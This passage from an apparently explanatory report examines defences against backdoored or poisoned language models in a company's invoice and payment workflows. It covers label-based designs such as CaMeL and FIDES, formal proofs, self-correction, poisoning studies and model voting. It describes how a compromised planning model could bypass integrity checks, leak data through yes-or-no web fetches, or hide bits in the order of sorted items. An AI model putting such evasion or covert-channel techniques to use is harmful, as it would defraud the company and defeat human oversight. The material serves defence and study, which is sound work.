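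Recovery is also the weakest of those three for the company. It limits the loss from a mass deletion to whatever changed since the last backup. But a backup can't take back data that an outsider has copied, and a bank may not be able to reverse a payment to a fraudulent account. The company has to rely on limiting authority and reach to protect against data theft and fraudulent payments.

Matsuoka's formula describes which conditions are necessary but doesn't estimate how likely they are, and he found no recorded attack that met all of them. The formula also leaves out misleading text. He accepts that a local chat model with no tools could still manipulate what its users read, even though it couldn't delete anything itself.

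### Labels that follow the data

Fixed permissions are a coarse control for an assistant that has to read private files in one task and send email in the next. Some newer designs label individual pieces of data and check the labels before every action. Two well-known examples from 2025 are CaMeL, by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, and FIDES, by Microsoft. Both were designed to stop prompt injection.

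CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program, without seeing any documents. A reading model extracts facts from documents but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. For example, if an employee asks the assistant to send the total of Larkfield's latest invoice to the employee's manager, the program has three steps:

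1. find the latest invoice from Larkfield;
2. have the reading model extract the total;
3. email the total to the manager.

An instruction hidden in the invoice might make the reading model return a false total. It can't change the recipient, because the planning model chose the recipient before the reading model opened the invoice.

FIDES lets the planning model work step by step and labels everything the model has read so far by how trustworthy it is and who may see it. Text from an untrusted source can stay in a sealed variable, which the planner can pass on without reading. Before an important action, ordinary software checks that nothing untrusted has influenced the planner. Before data leaves, it checks that the recipient may see everything the planner has read.

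Both designs assume that the planning model is trustworthy. Suppose the planner is the stranger's model, and a word in the employee's request is its trigger. In CaMeL, the planner could write a program that emails the total to an attacker's address. The interpreter would treat that address as coming from the user, because it appears in a program written from the user's request. In FIDES, the planner could propose a harmful payment before it has read anything untrusted, and the payment would pass the integrity check. As in Shkolnikov's design, the labels cover what the model has read but not its weights. Under Biba's rule, everything the planner writes should rank as low as the weights do.

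The confidentiality checks are much more reliable. If the invoice is labeled as visible only to employees, the software will refuse to send its contents to an outside address, whichever model proposed the email. This protection depends on the interpreter, the labels and the policies, which the planner can't change.

A hostile planner can still try to leak data indirectly. Suppose its program reads a salary of less than 131,072 euros and asks 17 yes-or-no questions about it, fetching one of two public web pages after each answer. Whoever runs those pages learns the exact salary, though no request contains any part of it. CaMeL has a stricter mode for such cases, which extends the salary's label to everything that depends on the answers. A company that distrusts its planner would need that mode, while someone concerned only about prompt injection might consider the risk remote, because an honest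 planner has little reason to write such a program.

Labels can also miss secrets stored in the model's weights. If the company has fine-tuned the model on its own invoices, the model could reproduce some of that data without reading any labelled file. To close this gap, the company would have to treat all the model's output as confidential.

| Protection | Does it survive a compromised planning model? |
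|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a document can't choose the action | No, because the planner can write a program that obeys them |
| The recipient of an email or payment comes from the user | No, because the planner can supply its own |
| Labelled private data goes only to permitted readers | Yes, if the software also tracks indirect routes |
| A tool refuses actions outside a fixed policy | Yes, if the policy doesn't rely on the planner's word |

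The company could fix the integrity labels by marking everything the planner writes as untrusted. Every important action would then have to pass an independent check or get a person's approval, which would remove much of the convenience of these designs.

A simpler option for routine work is to have a programmer write the plan once, so that no model has to. This works for screening invoices because the steps are the same every time. The untrusted model can then do the reading, since both designs already allow for hostile output from the model in that role. It could still return a false total, but the total would be labeled untrusted, and the payment program would have to compare it with the order before paying.

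## When can an output be checked so well that its source does not matter?

Checking an invoice's total against the order catches a false total only if the order is right. Some answers allow a much stronger check, which shows whether they are correct no matter who or what produced them. Most of these are hard to find but easy to check.

Factoring is the standard example. To find the two primes whose product is 8,633, a person without a computer has to try one prime after another until the 24th, 89, divides it evenly. Checking that 89 and 97 are correct takes one multiplication. When the primes have 300 digits each, nobody knows how to recover them from their product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, but checking a proposed pair takes only about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly. The company could safely use such factors from a model it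 knew to be compromised once it had multiplied them to check, a step that in Biba's terms endorses them.

Even this check can't make a model produce an answer when it reports finding none, and it doesn't show who else knows the answer. If the company asked the model to generate two primes for an encryption key, a compromised model could supply a pair that the attacker already had. Both numbers would be prime, but the attacker could read everything the key protected.

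Factoring also has only one right answer, unlike many business questions. Suppose the company made a single payment to Larkfield Paper and wants to know which of 40 open invoices it covered. The model proposes a set of invoices, and a short program checks that they add up to the payment. There are about 1.1 trillion possible sets. If the invoices total 400,000 euros, there are only about 40 million possible totals in cents, so an average total matches more than 27,000 sets. A compromised model could pick a set that has the correct total but makes a false invoice look settled.

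### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematical proofs are also hard to find, and people can write them in a form that a computer can check. In a formal proof, every step applies one of a fixed list of rules to earlier steps, so the checker can confirm each step without any knowledge of the subject. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a small part of the software called the kernel makes the final check.

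On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 372 families of related results, from an evaluation that gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

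For the others, a reader has to work through the written argument or trust somebody who has. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problems, while Fakti.bg reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them. In a formal proof, a wrong sign would normally make a later step fail, and the checker would reject the proof.

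Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, which make up more than half of the total. Another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Reading a difficult proof takes so long that mathematicians use its source to decide whether to start. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that correctness in such work was “hard to establish without expert review”.

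With a formal proof, an outsider can confirm a result without expertise in the mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a Lean proof. The company noze wrote in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) that it had no standing to judge the results but could discuss how they were guaranteed.

### The checker and the statement

A user of a formal proof still has to trust the checker. A bug in the checker's kernel could let a false proof through, so its designers keep it small enough for people to review, and others have written independent checkers for the same proofs. A Lean file can also add its own assumptions or use a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean can list every assumption a theorem relies on, and a careful user reads that list. A Lean file can also run code while Lean processes it, so a file from an untrusted model should be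 processed in a sandbox, and a separate program should recheck the finished proof.

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means, so the user must also trust the statement. Suppose a model proves that every automatically approved invoice has a matching order. If a mistake in the definitions means that no invoice ever counts as automatically approved, the theorem is true even if the system automatically approves invoices that have no matching order.

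OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, shows a related difficulty. In September 2026 the company published a solution with a paper and a Lean formalization. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model developed the solution in about 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17.

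A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So readers who trusted the paper because of the Lean certificate were relying on an argument that no computer had checked.

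A hostile author could deliberately attach a valid proof of something harmless to a false claim. Users can defend against this by writing the formal statement themselves, or at least by reading it along with every definition it depends on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof.

### Code that carries its own proof

Programs can come with proofs too. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, described how the core of an operating system could accept a program from an untrusted source if a proof of its safety came with it. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, gave more of the details. The method has four steps:

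1. The user publishes a safety policy. It sets out which operations a program may perform, what will be true when the program starts and what must be true when it finishes.
2. The supplier derives a logical formula from the program, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The supplier proves it and sends the program and the proof together.
3. The user's software derives the same formula again from the program it received, and checks that the proof really proves it.
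4. If the check succeeds, the user runs the program as often as needed, with no further safety checks while it runs.

Suppose a stranger supplies a tiny program that looks up one of 12 monthly totals, which sit one after another in memory. The policy lets it read only those 12 places. The program adds the month m, a number from 0 to 11, to the address of the first total, and reads whatever is stored there. The read is safe if the address lies between "first" and "first + 11". The verification condition is therefore

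for every m: if 0 ≤ m ≤ 11, then first ≤ first + m ≤ first + 11

This is easy to prove. If the stranger changes the program to add m + 1 instead, the formula requires first + m + 1 to be at most first + 11, which is false when m is 11. A false formula has no valid proof, so the stranger can't supply one. A proof about a different program would fail too, because the user's software derives the formula itself. Nothing in the Navier–Stokes release tied the Lean proof to the paper in this way.

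Necula considers code signing weaker than proof-carrying code, because signing depends on personal authority and even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. Tampering with proof-carrying code or its proof usually makes the proof check fail. If the check still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. The user has to trust only the proof checker and the policy, so they don't need to know who wrote the code.

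### What the specification leaves out

In this method, "safe" means only that the code meets the policy. Necula's main example is a short function that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires it to respect the layout of data in memory and to return an integer. It doesn't require that integer to be the sum, so a function that always returned zero would pass. Necula's theorem also guarantees a proper result only if the program finishes, so one stuck in an endless loop would pass too. He ignores sums too large for the machine to store, to keep the example simple.

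Necula's aim was to protect the host computer, and the policy was sensible for that purpose. Anyone who wants correct results needs a more detailed specification, and gaps in it are easy to overlook. Suppose the company asks for a program that sorts payments by due date, and specifies only that the output must be in date order. A program that returns an empty list meets that specification. The company can rule this out by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same payments as the input.

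The program still determines the order of payments that fall due on the same day. If the list contains 32 pairs of such payments, a hostile program could encode 32 bits in their order, as much as the TrojanStego models hid in one text. Requiring ties to be sorted by invoice number would leave only one acceptable output and close this channel. But the specification would still allow the program to run slowly, or to copy the payments to another file before sorting them.

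### Checking code from a compromised model

The company can check code that its model writes in three ways. Suppose the model writes a function to calculate what the company owes on an invoice after discounts. For about one invoice number in 10,000, the function secretly adds 5%.

Tests run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A thousand random invoice numbers would have only about a 10% chance of including one that triggers the sabotage. Programmers often use a tool that reports which lines the tests never ran, and it would expose the sabotage if the code that adds the extra 5% were on its own line. A hostile author could avoid this by building the same rule into a formula that runs every time.

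Tests also have to come from a source the attacker doesn't control. If the same model writes the function and the tests, the tests are no more trustworthy than the function. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment with self-revising agents, the attacker supplied tests that only insecure code could pass.

Static analysis examines code without running it. The usual tools search for known kinds of flaw, such as a database query assembled from unchecked text. They wouldn't normally flag a function that multiplies by 1.05. A hostile author can also hide the flaws these tools do look for by running a public tool in advance and rewriting the code until it passes. Some analysers can prove that one kind of fault, such as reading past the end of a list, can't occur, which amounts to formal verification with a very narrow specification.

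Formal verification proves that code meets its specification for every input. If the specification gives the exact formula for the amount owed on each invoice, a function that adds 5% to even one invoice cannot be proved correct.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What a hostile author could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The code gave the right results on the inputs tried | Wrong results on any other input |
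| Search for known flaws | The tool recognized none of the flaws on its list | Flaws that aren't on the list, or that are written in a form the tool misses |
| Formal verification | The specification holds for every input it covers | Anything the specification leaves out |

All three have an advantage over testing the model itself. To catch backdoors like those of Hubinger's group and Mada, a tester would have to find the trigger. Someone who checks the code that the company is about to use doesn't need to find it, because if the trigger was present, the harmful lines are already in the file.

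Some of those lines may be easy to recognize. Paxton-Fear's fine-tuned model wrote code that let an outsider run commands, a familiar flaw that scanners look for. A more careful attacker could train a model only on flawed code that popular scanners had failed to flag. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against accidental flaws than against deliberate ones.

Formal verification has usually been too laborious for ordinary business software. Necula notes that writing proofs can be hard, slow and dependent on human help, which is why his method leaves the work to the supplier. Language models may make verification more practical, because a model that can write Lean proofs of research mathematics can probably also write proofs about simple programs. The model doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker will reject a bad proof from any source. The company could let the stranger's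 model write both the payment function and the proof, as long as a person wrote the specification.

Most of the work would then be writing the specification. A programmer can state exactly how much is owed on an invoice, because the amount follows from a contract, and can also state exactly that a query may read only two named tables. It would be much harder to specify a program that produces useful reports on suppliers, so the company would probably do best to verify the small programs that guard its database and payments and run the rest with few permissions.

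### Getting right answers from a faulty program

A checker can only reject a wrong answer. But for some functions, a technique called self-correction can get the right answer from a program that is wrong on some inputs, without finding out which inputs those are. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld described it in 1990.

It works for linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Suppose f(x) is the remainder when 7x is divided by 101, for whole numbers x from 0 to 100. All arithmetic wraps round at 101. The right answer for x = 20 is 39. An attacker has supplied a program P that computes f correctly for most inputs but returns 0 for x = 20.

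Instead of asking for P(20), the user picks a random number r and computes

P(x + r) − P(r)

If r is 58, the program receives 78 and 58 and returns 41 and 2. Their difference is 39, which is correct, and the program never received 20 as an input.

Each number sent to the program is completely random, because adding a fixed x to a random r gives another random number. If the program errs on 10% of inputs, each of the two queries has a 10% chance of hitting an error, so one round fails at most 20% of the time. This limit holds for every x, including any the attacker singled out.

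The user can then repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the majority answer. For a majority of 15 independent rounds to be wrong, at least eight must fail. The probability of that is at most

Σ C(15, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 8 to 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of 15. It comes to about 0.4%. With 31 rounds it falls to about one in 11,000.

The argument assumes that the program's answers don't depend on earlier queries. Neither query reveals x by itself, but anyone who sees both can find x by subtracting one from the other. A hosted service that recognized the pair could therefore choose false answers to suit x. A model with fixed weights, run on the company's own server with no memory between requests, can't do this.

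### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Like Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's faulty program, a backdoored model is right on most inputs, but somebody chose the few on which it is wrong. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues use the same idea to neutralize backdoors, including undetectable ones. Their methods only send the model inputs and read its outputs.

The defense succeeds if its cleaned-up answers are practically the same as those of a clean model that the defender would be happy to use, whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can test with random examples. The proofs assume nothing else about the model, but they do assume that the correct answers follow a certain kind of mathematical pattern, which the attacker can't change.

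One pattern covers rules about yes-or-no facts. Suppose the right rule is to flag an invoice if its bank account is new and its amount is over a limit. Let a be −1 if the account is new and +1 if not, let b be −1 if the amount is over the limit and +1 if not, and let −1 mean "flag". The rule is then

answer = ½ + ½a + ½b − ½ab

Any rule about yes-or-no facts is a sum of this kind, with a weight on each product of facts. The method works when every weight is either zero or at least some threshold τ in size. Many simple rules qualify, including those that depend on only a few facts and those that a short decision tree can express. The defender proceeds as follows:

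1. Query the suspect model to find which products have large weights. With 30 facts there are about a billion possible products, but a known algorithm finds the important ones without trying them all.
2. Keep the list of products and throw away the model's weights.
3. Estimate each weight afresh from trusted examples with correct answers.

An attacker can't influence the list without making the model noticeably less accurate. Suppose the model's mean squared error is at most ε₀, and a rule of the required kind also fits the correct answers to within ε₀. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no weight in the model can differ from the true one by more than 2√ε₀. If ε₀ is at most (τ/6)², that difference is at most τ/3. Products that belong in the rule then have weights of at least 2τ/3 in the model and all others have at most τ/3, so a cutoff of τ/2 separates them. Any sufficiently accurate model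 therefore gives the same list, with or without a backdoor, and the new weights come from data that the attacker never touched.

The accuracy requirement is strict. For the two-fact rule above, τ is ½, and the theorem for yes-or-no answers allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)², or about 0.17%. The tax authority's model has an error rate of 10%, far above that limit. The defender also needs some trusted examples, and could learn such a simple rule from those alone. The method saves work with more complicated rules, where finding the important products from random examples alone is believed to be very slow.

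### Prices and other quantities

Goldwasser and colleagues also cover answers that are close to a linear function of several measured quantities, such as a shipping price calculated from weights and distances. Simple self-correction fails here because such quantities have limits. Subtracting a random shipment from the one being priced can give a negative weight, for which the model's answer is meaningless, or inputs in a region where the attacker has corrupted the model.

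The solution is to choose two random points on a straight line with the input. A linear function changes at a constant rate along any line, so the model's answers at those two points determine what its answer at the input should be. The difficulty is choosing the points so that each is spread evenly over all possible inputs. Picking the second point evenly along the line would not achieve this. In a 50-dimensional ball, half of the points picked this way on a line from the centre would fall in the inner half of the radius, which contains less than one part in 10¹⁵ of the volume. The paper works out how to choose the points correctly, then repeats the calculation and takes the median.

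This method needs no trusted examples, and the number of queries stays the same as the number of quantities grows, but the errors increase. With 50 quantities, the model must be accurate to within one cent on most inputs to guarantee a final answer within ten euros. In the basic version, an attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that margin. A refined version, which uses trusted examples, prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, provided that the noise in the true prices is harmless. Using more points on the line extends the basic method to polynomials, but errors then grow much faster.

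### Why this doesn't work for open-ended language

Rewording an invoice several times and taking the majority verdict is closer to randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many inputs near the original, than to self-correction. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that smoothing helps against inputs designed to fool a model that has not been tampered with, but not against backdoors. An attacker can corrupt the answers for an input and everything near it while hardly changing the model's average accuracy. Self-correction avoids this by running the model on random inputs that may have nothing in common with the original.

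No known method works out the answer for a particular text input from the answers for random ones. For example, nobody can summarize a supplier's report by combining it with a random document, summarizing the result and subtracting the random document's summary. Majority voting also requires answers that can match exactly, and two good summaries of the same report rarely do.

The theorems also require the model to be accurate on inputs spread evenly over all the possibilities, but almost all possible strings of words are nonsense. Tax filings and invoices don't fit this assumption either, even when reduced to yes-or-no facts, because most combinations of those facts never occur. The theorems therefore aren't enough for the tax authority in the paper's opening example.

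Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that if the right answers follow no pattern, querying the suspect model gives the defender no more information than looking at random correct examples, and cleaning the model takes about as many examples as training a new one. They leave open whether patterns common in real data would also let the defender clean the model with fewer examples, and whether access to its weights would help.

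## What can be done with outputs that no program can check?

Suppose Larkfield Paper sends the company a 40-page annual report, and the downloaded model reduces it to one page. The summary gives the correct turnover and directors and describes the new warehouse, but it leaves out a table on page 31 showing that one delivery in six arrived late. A program that compared each sentence of the summary with the report would find no error, yet a manager who reads only the summary will probably renew the contract.

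Advice, rankings and screening decisions have the same weakness, because a plausible answer can serve an attacker without being false. Fendley and colleagues use the term "meta-task" for attacks that give a model's output some general property, such as an insulting tone, instead of a fixed word or label, so there is no particular string for a filter to match.

### Finding a slant among ordinary mistakes

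Uncompromised models leave things out too. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 summarized 100 emergency-department visits. Of the summaries, 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% contained invented details and 47% omitted clinically relevant information. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones probably do better. But as long as accidental omissions are common, a reader who notices an omission has little reason to suspect sabotage.

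A slant is easier to see across many cases. In another experiment that Artsi and colleagues describe, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different descriptions of the patient's social background. The medical details stayed the same, but the recommendations changed. Labelling a patient as LGBTQIA+ led the models to suggest mental health assessments six to seven times more often than was clinically justified. There is no sign that anyone planted this slant, so the method can reveal a slant without showing its source.

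The company could run the same kind of test on its suppliers. It would take 200 old reports, make two copies of each, and put Larkfield's name on one and an invented name on the other. The model would then score every copy. If the name makes no difference, each version should get the higher score about half the time, leaving out ties. A split of 120 to 80 or worse would happen by chance less than once in 100 tries. With 300 suppliers to test, though, one or two names that don't affect the scores would probably produce such a split.

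It takes less work to replace every supplier's name with a code before the model reads the report. A backdoor triggered by a supplier's name then won't activate. This doesn't help if the trigger is something still in the report, such as a product, a phrase or a writing style.

### Poisoned medical advice

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* reports that in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues, medical misinformation in just 0.001% of the training tokens made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text. That is one token in 100,000, but still about six times the share that 250 poisoned documents made up in the training data of the largest models Souly and colleagues trained.

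The training data also contains accurate text on the same subjects as the false medical claims, and Artsi and colleagues reported a modest 4.8% increase in harmful completions. A doctor using the model would be unlikely to notice this increase, but it could affect many patients if enough doctors used the model.

The most popular open benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models either, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research team works. This is likely because errors on one subject barely change an average score, as with the tax authority's model. Many medical benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions, and answering those is a different task from writing advice.

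Editing the weights directly can have a similarly narrow effect. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, while maintaining its performance on other biomedical tasks. They checked the result with 1,025 false facts. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* therefore advises against using benchmark scores as the main sign that a model is safe.

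### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things, such as "this drug treats this disease". Software picks out the medical claims in an answer and looks for matching links. The links don't come from the suspect model, so how confident an answer sounds doesn't affect the result.

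The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught (recall, R) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision, P), was 85.7%:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for P gives about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. In ordinary use, the share of false alarms would probably be higher, because harmful answers are rarer. If half of the test passages were harmful, the check must have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, if only one answer in 100 were harmful, about one alarm in 25 would be real.

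The check also depends on the graph. People build such graphs from the medical literature, and *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) examines whether an attacker could corrupt one with a malicious paper written by a language model. The company has a similar problem if it lets the model update supplier records from incoming invoices and then checks new invoices against those records. A false bank account would pass because the model had already entered it in the record.

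Checking a summary against a knowledge graph can catch false claims but not omissions. Every claim in the summary could pass while Larkfield's late deliveries were still missing. A person or another system can catch the omission only with information about what the summary should have included.

### Can a reviewer catch sabotage?

The obvious option is to have a person check them. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested how well professional programmers notice planted flaws. They recruited 30 developers from three companies, including 12 who worked in cybersecurity, and split them into three groups of ten. One group had a tool that wrote code from a description in English, another had a completion tool that suggested the next few words of code, and the third had no AI tool but could search the web.

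Both tools ran on a model with 6.1 billion weights that the researchers had poisoned. Each developer had to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database and find the network address of a website. Nobody told them about the poisoning. The triggers were words that anyone doing these tasks would naturally type, such as "sql query". The percentages below show how many developers wrote code with each flaw, and the figures in brackets show how many did so by accepting the planted code.

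| Flaw | Code generator | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the program | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database query open to injected commands | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| System command open to injected commands | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Security experts did no better overall. None of the eight who had an AI tool used a secure encryption key. Most developers with the code generator skimmed its suggestions and confirmed that the program ran. One expert repaired the database query and tried to generate a random key, but hit errors, ran short of time and accepted the planted key.

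Oh and colleagues had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so their experiment can't separate the effect of sabotage from the effect of using an assistant. They cite an earlier test of GitHub Copilot in which about 40% of 1,689 generated programs had vulnerabilities without deliberate poisoning. The groups were also small, and the tasks weren't the developers' own work. In the database task, nine out of ten developers wrote the same kind of flaw without help, so reviewers like them are unlikely to catch it in a model's code.

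Code is easier to review than advice, since a programmer can run it or put it through a scanner. A manager can check a summary of a supplier report only by comparing it with the full report, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

### Following advice too much or too little

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. Artsi and colleagues describe a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians from emergency, internal and family medicine. Physicians with a language model were not significantly more accurate or faster than those without one, although the model alone scored 90%. Those with the model were more likely to settle on a narrow list of possible diagnoses, which raised concerns about over-reliance. The lack of improvement also suggests that they often didn't use the model's correct answers.

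A useful reviewer has to tell good outputs from bad ones. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right ones that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If 1% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer corrects half of them but spoils 2% of the others, the error rate rises to about 2.5%. Review may still be worthwhile for invoices, because holding a genuine invoice for a day costs much less than paying a false one. With medical advice, missing a wrong answer and spoiling a correct one can both hurt someone.

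People probably review a model's output more critically if they form their own judgment first. One of the developers who rejected some of the planted code told Oh and colleagues that starting with the tool would have kept her from considering other solutions. The company could have its clerk judge an invoice before seeing the model's verdict, because a clerk who sees "approved" first is likely to look for reasons to agree.

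The company can also test its reviewers by slipping known false invoices into their queue. If they catch 14 out of 20, their estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 88%. The test invoices should include subtle frauds, or the estimate will be too high.

### Should the company ask several models?

Another proposal is to give the same invoice to several models and trust the answer if they agree. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each model has a 5% chance of being compromised. If the risks are independent, the chance that two models are both compromised is

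0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

Now suppose that half of each model's risk comes from a cause that affects both. There is a 2.5% chance that this cause compromises the two together, and otherwise each has about a 2.6% chance of its own. The total is

0.025 + 0.975 × 0.0256² ≈ 2.6%

This is about ten times the independent figure. Adding a third model would cut the independent risk to about 0.01%, but the shared cause would still compromise all three 2.5% of the time.

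It also matters whether the models' compromises share a cause. Two attackers working separately would rarely choose the same trigger, so even if both models had backdoors, a false invoice would usually fool only one of them. A shared cause, such as the same base model, the same teacher, or the same poisoned web pages in training, is likely to give both models the same trigger and the same wrong answer. A hidden instruction in an invoice is also a shared cause, since every model reads it, including the uncompromised ones.

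### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Engineers had a similar hope for ordinary software. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

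Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

The shared failures came from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs from different universities also shared failures. Knight and Leveson tested only one small program, and they claimed only that voting may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts.

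*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Combining five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. They computed the circle that passes through three points, when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

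Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting removed unusual failures but left many of the shared ones. A company that adds two unrelated, uncompromised models to a compromised one would probably get the same benefit, because the backdoor would be the unusual failure.

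### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models agree on wrong answers far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different developers.

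Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

When models tend to make the same errors, a vote among them can do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

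*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a similar result for forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while errors among human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally good and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging them reduces random error about as much as using this many independent ones:

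n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This comes to about 1.2 for three models with ρ = 0.77 and about 2.1 for three people with ρ = 0.2. Adding more models at the same correlation would never give the company the benefit of more than 1.3 independent ones.

The numbers show that agreement between models is weaker evidence of a right answer than the count of models suggests. They don't measure how often two models share a backdoor, because no attacker caused these errors. An attacker with a backdoor in one of three models needs only one more vote for a majority, and he can look for false invoices that ordinary models already tend to pass.

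### Using disagreement as an alarm

Disagreement among the models is more useful to the company than agreement. The company could pay an invoice without further review only if every model approves it, and send the rest to a clerk. An attacker would have to fool all the models to get a false invoice through. This rule also produces more false alarms. If three models each wrongly flag a different 2% of genuine invoices, the clerk has to look at 6% of them.

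The original developer's release would be a natural choice for the comparison, because it lacks whatever the stranger added during fine-tuning. But it shares anything planted earlier, so a model from another developer would cover more possibilities. Each model should read the invoice itself. If the second model reads only the first one's explanation, a compromised first model controls all of the second model's input.

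A second model asked to grade the first may also mark a wrong answer as right because it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that this tends to make judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, often by more when the model comes from the judge's own developer.

### If nothing is trusted, what is the model good for?

A company that distrusts every output can still save work by using a model, because not every output needs the same check. A payment to a fraudulent account may be impossible to recover, so it needs a more careful check than the first draft of a letter, which wastes only a few minutes if it is poor.

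Suppose it takes a clerk €5 worth of time to check an invoice, and the clerk recognizes 70% of false ones. The check pays for itself if

chance that the invoice is false × 0.7 × amount > €5

For a €46,000 invoice, a one-in-6,400 chance of a wrong answer is enough to justify a check. For a €40 invoice, the chance would have to be about 18%. The company can't use its average error rate to estimate this chance, because an attacker puts errors where they are most profitable. It should base its checks mainly on how much a wrong answer could cost and whether anyone could reverse its effects.

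### Auditing what the model passes

If clerks examine only flagged invoices, the company never learns about false ones that the model approved, and the model's record looks better than it is. The tax example from Goldwasser and colleagues relies on the same gap. The company therefore needs to check some approved invoices too.

A small random sample would miss most rare frauds. Auditors often make the chance of a check proportional to the amount of money. For example, the company might check an invoice for €a with probability a/20,000, and check every invoice above €20,000. If it pays €20 million a year, it would make at most about 1,000 checks a year.

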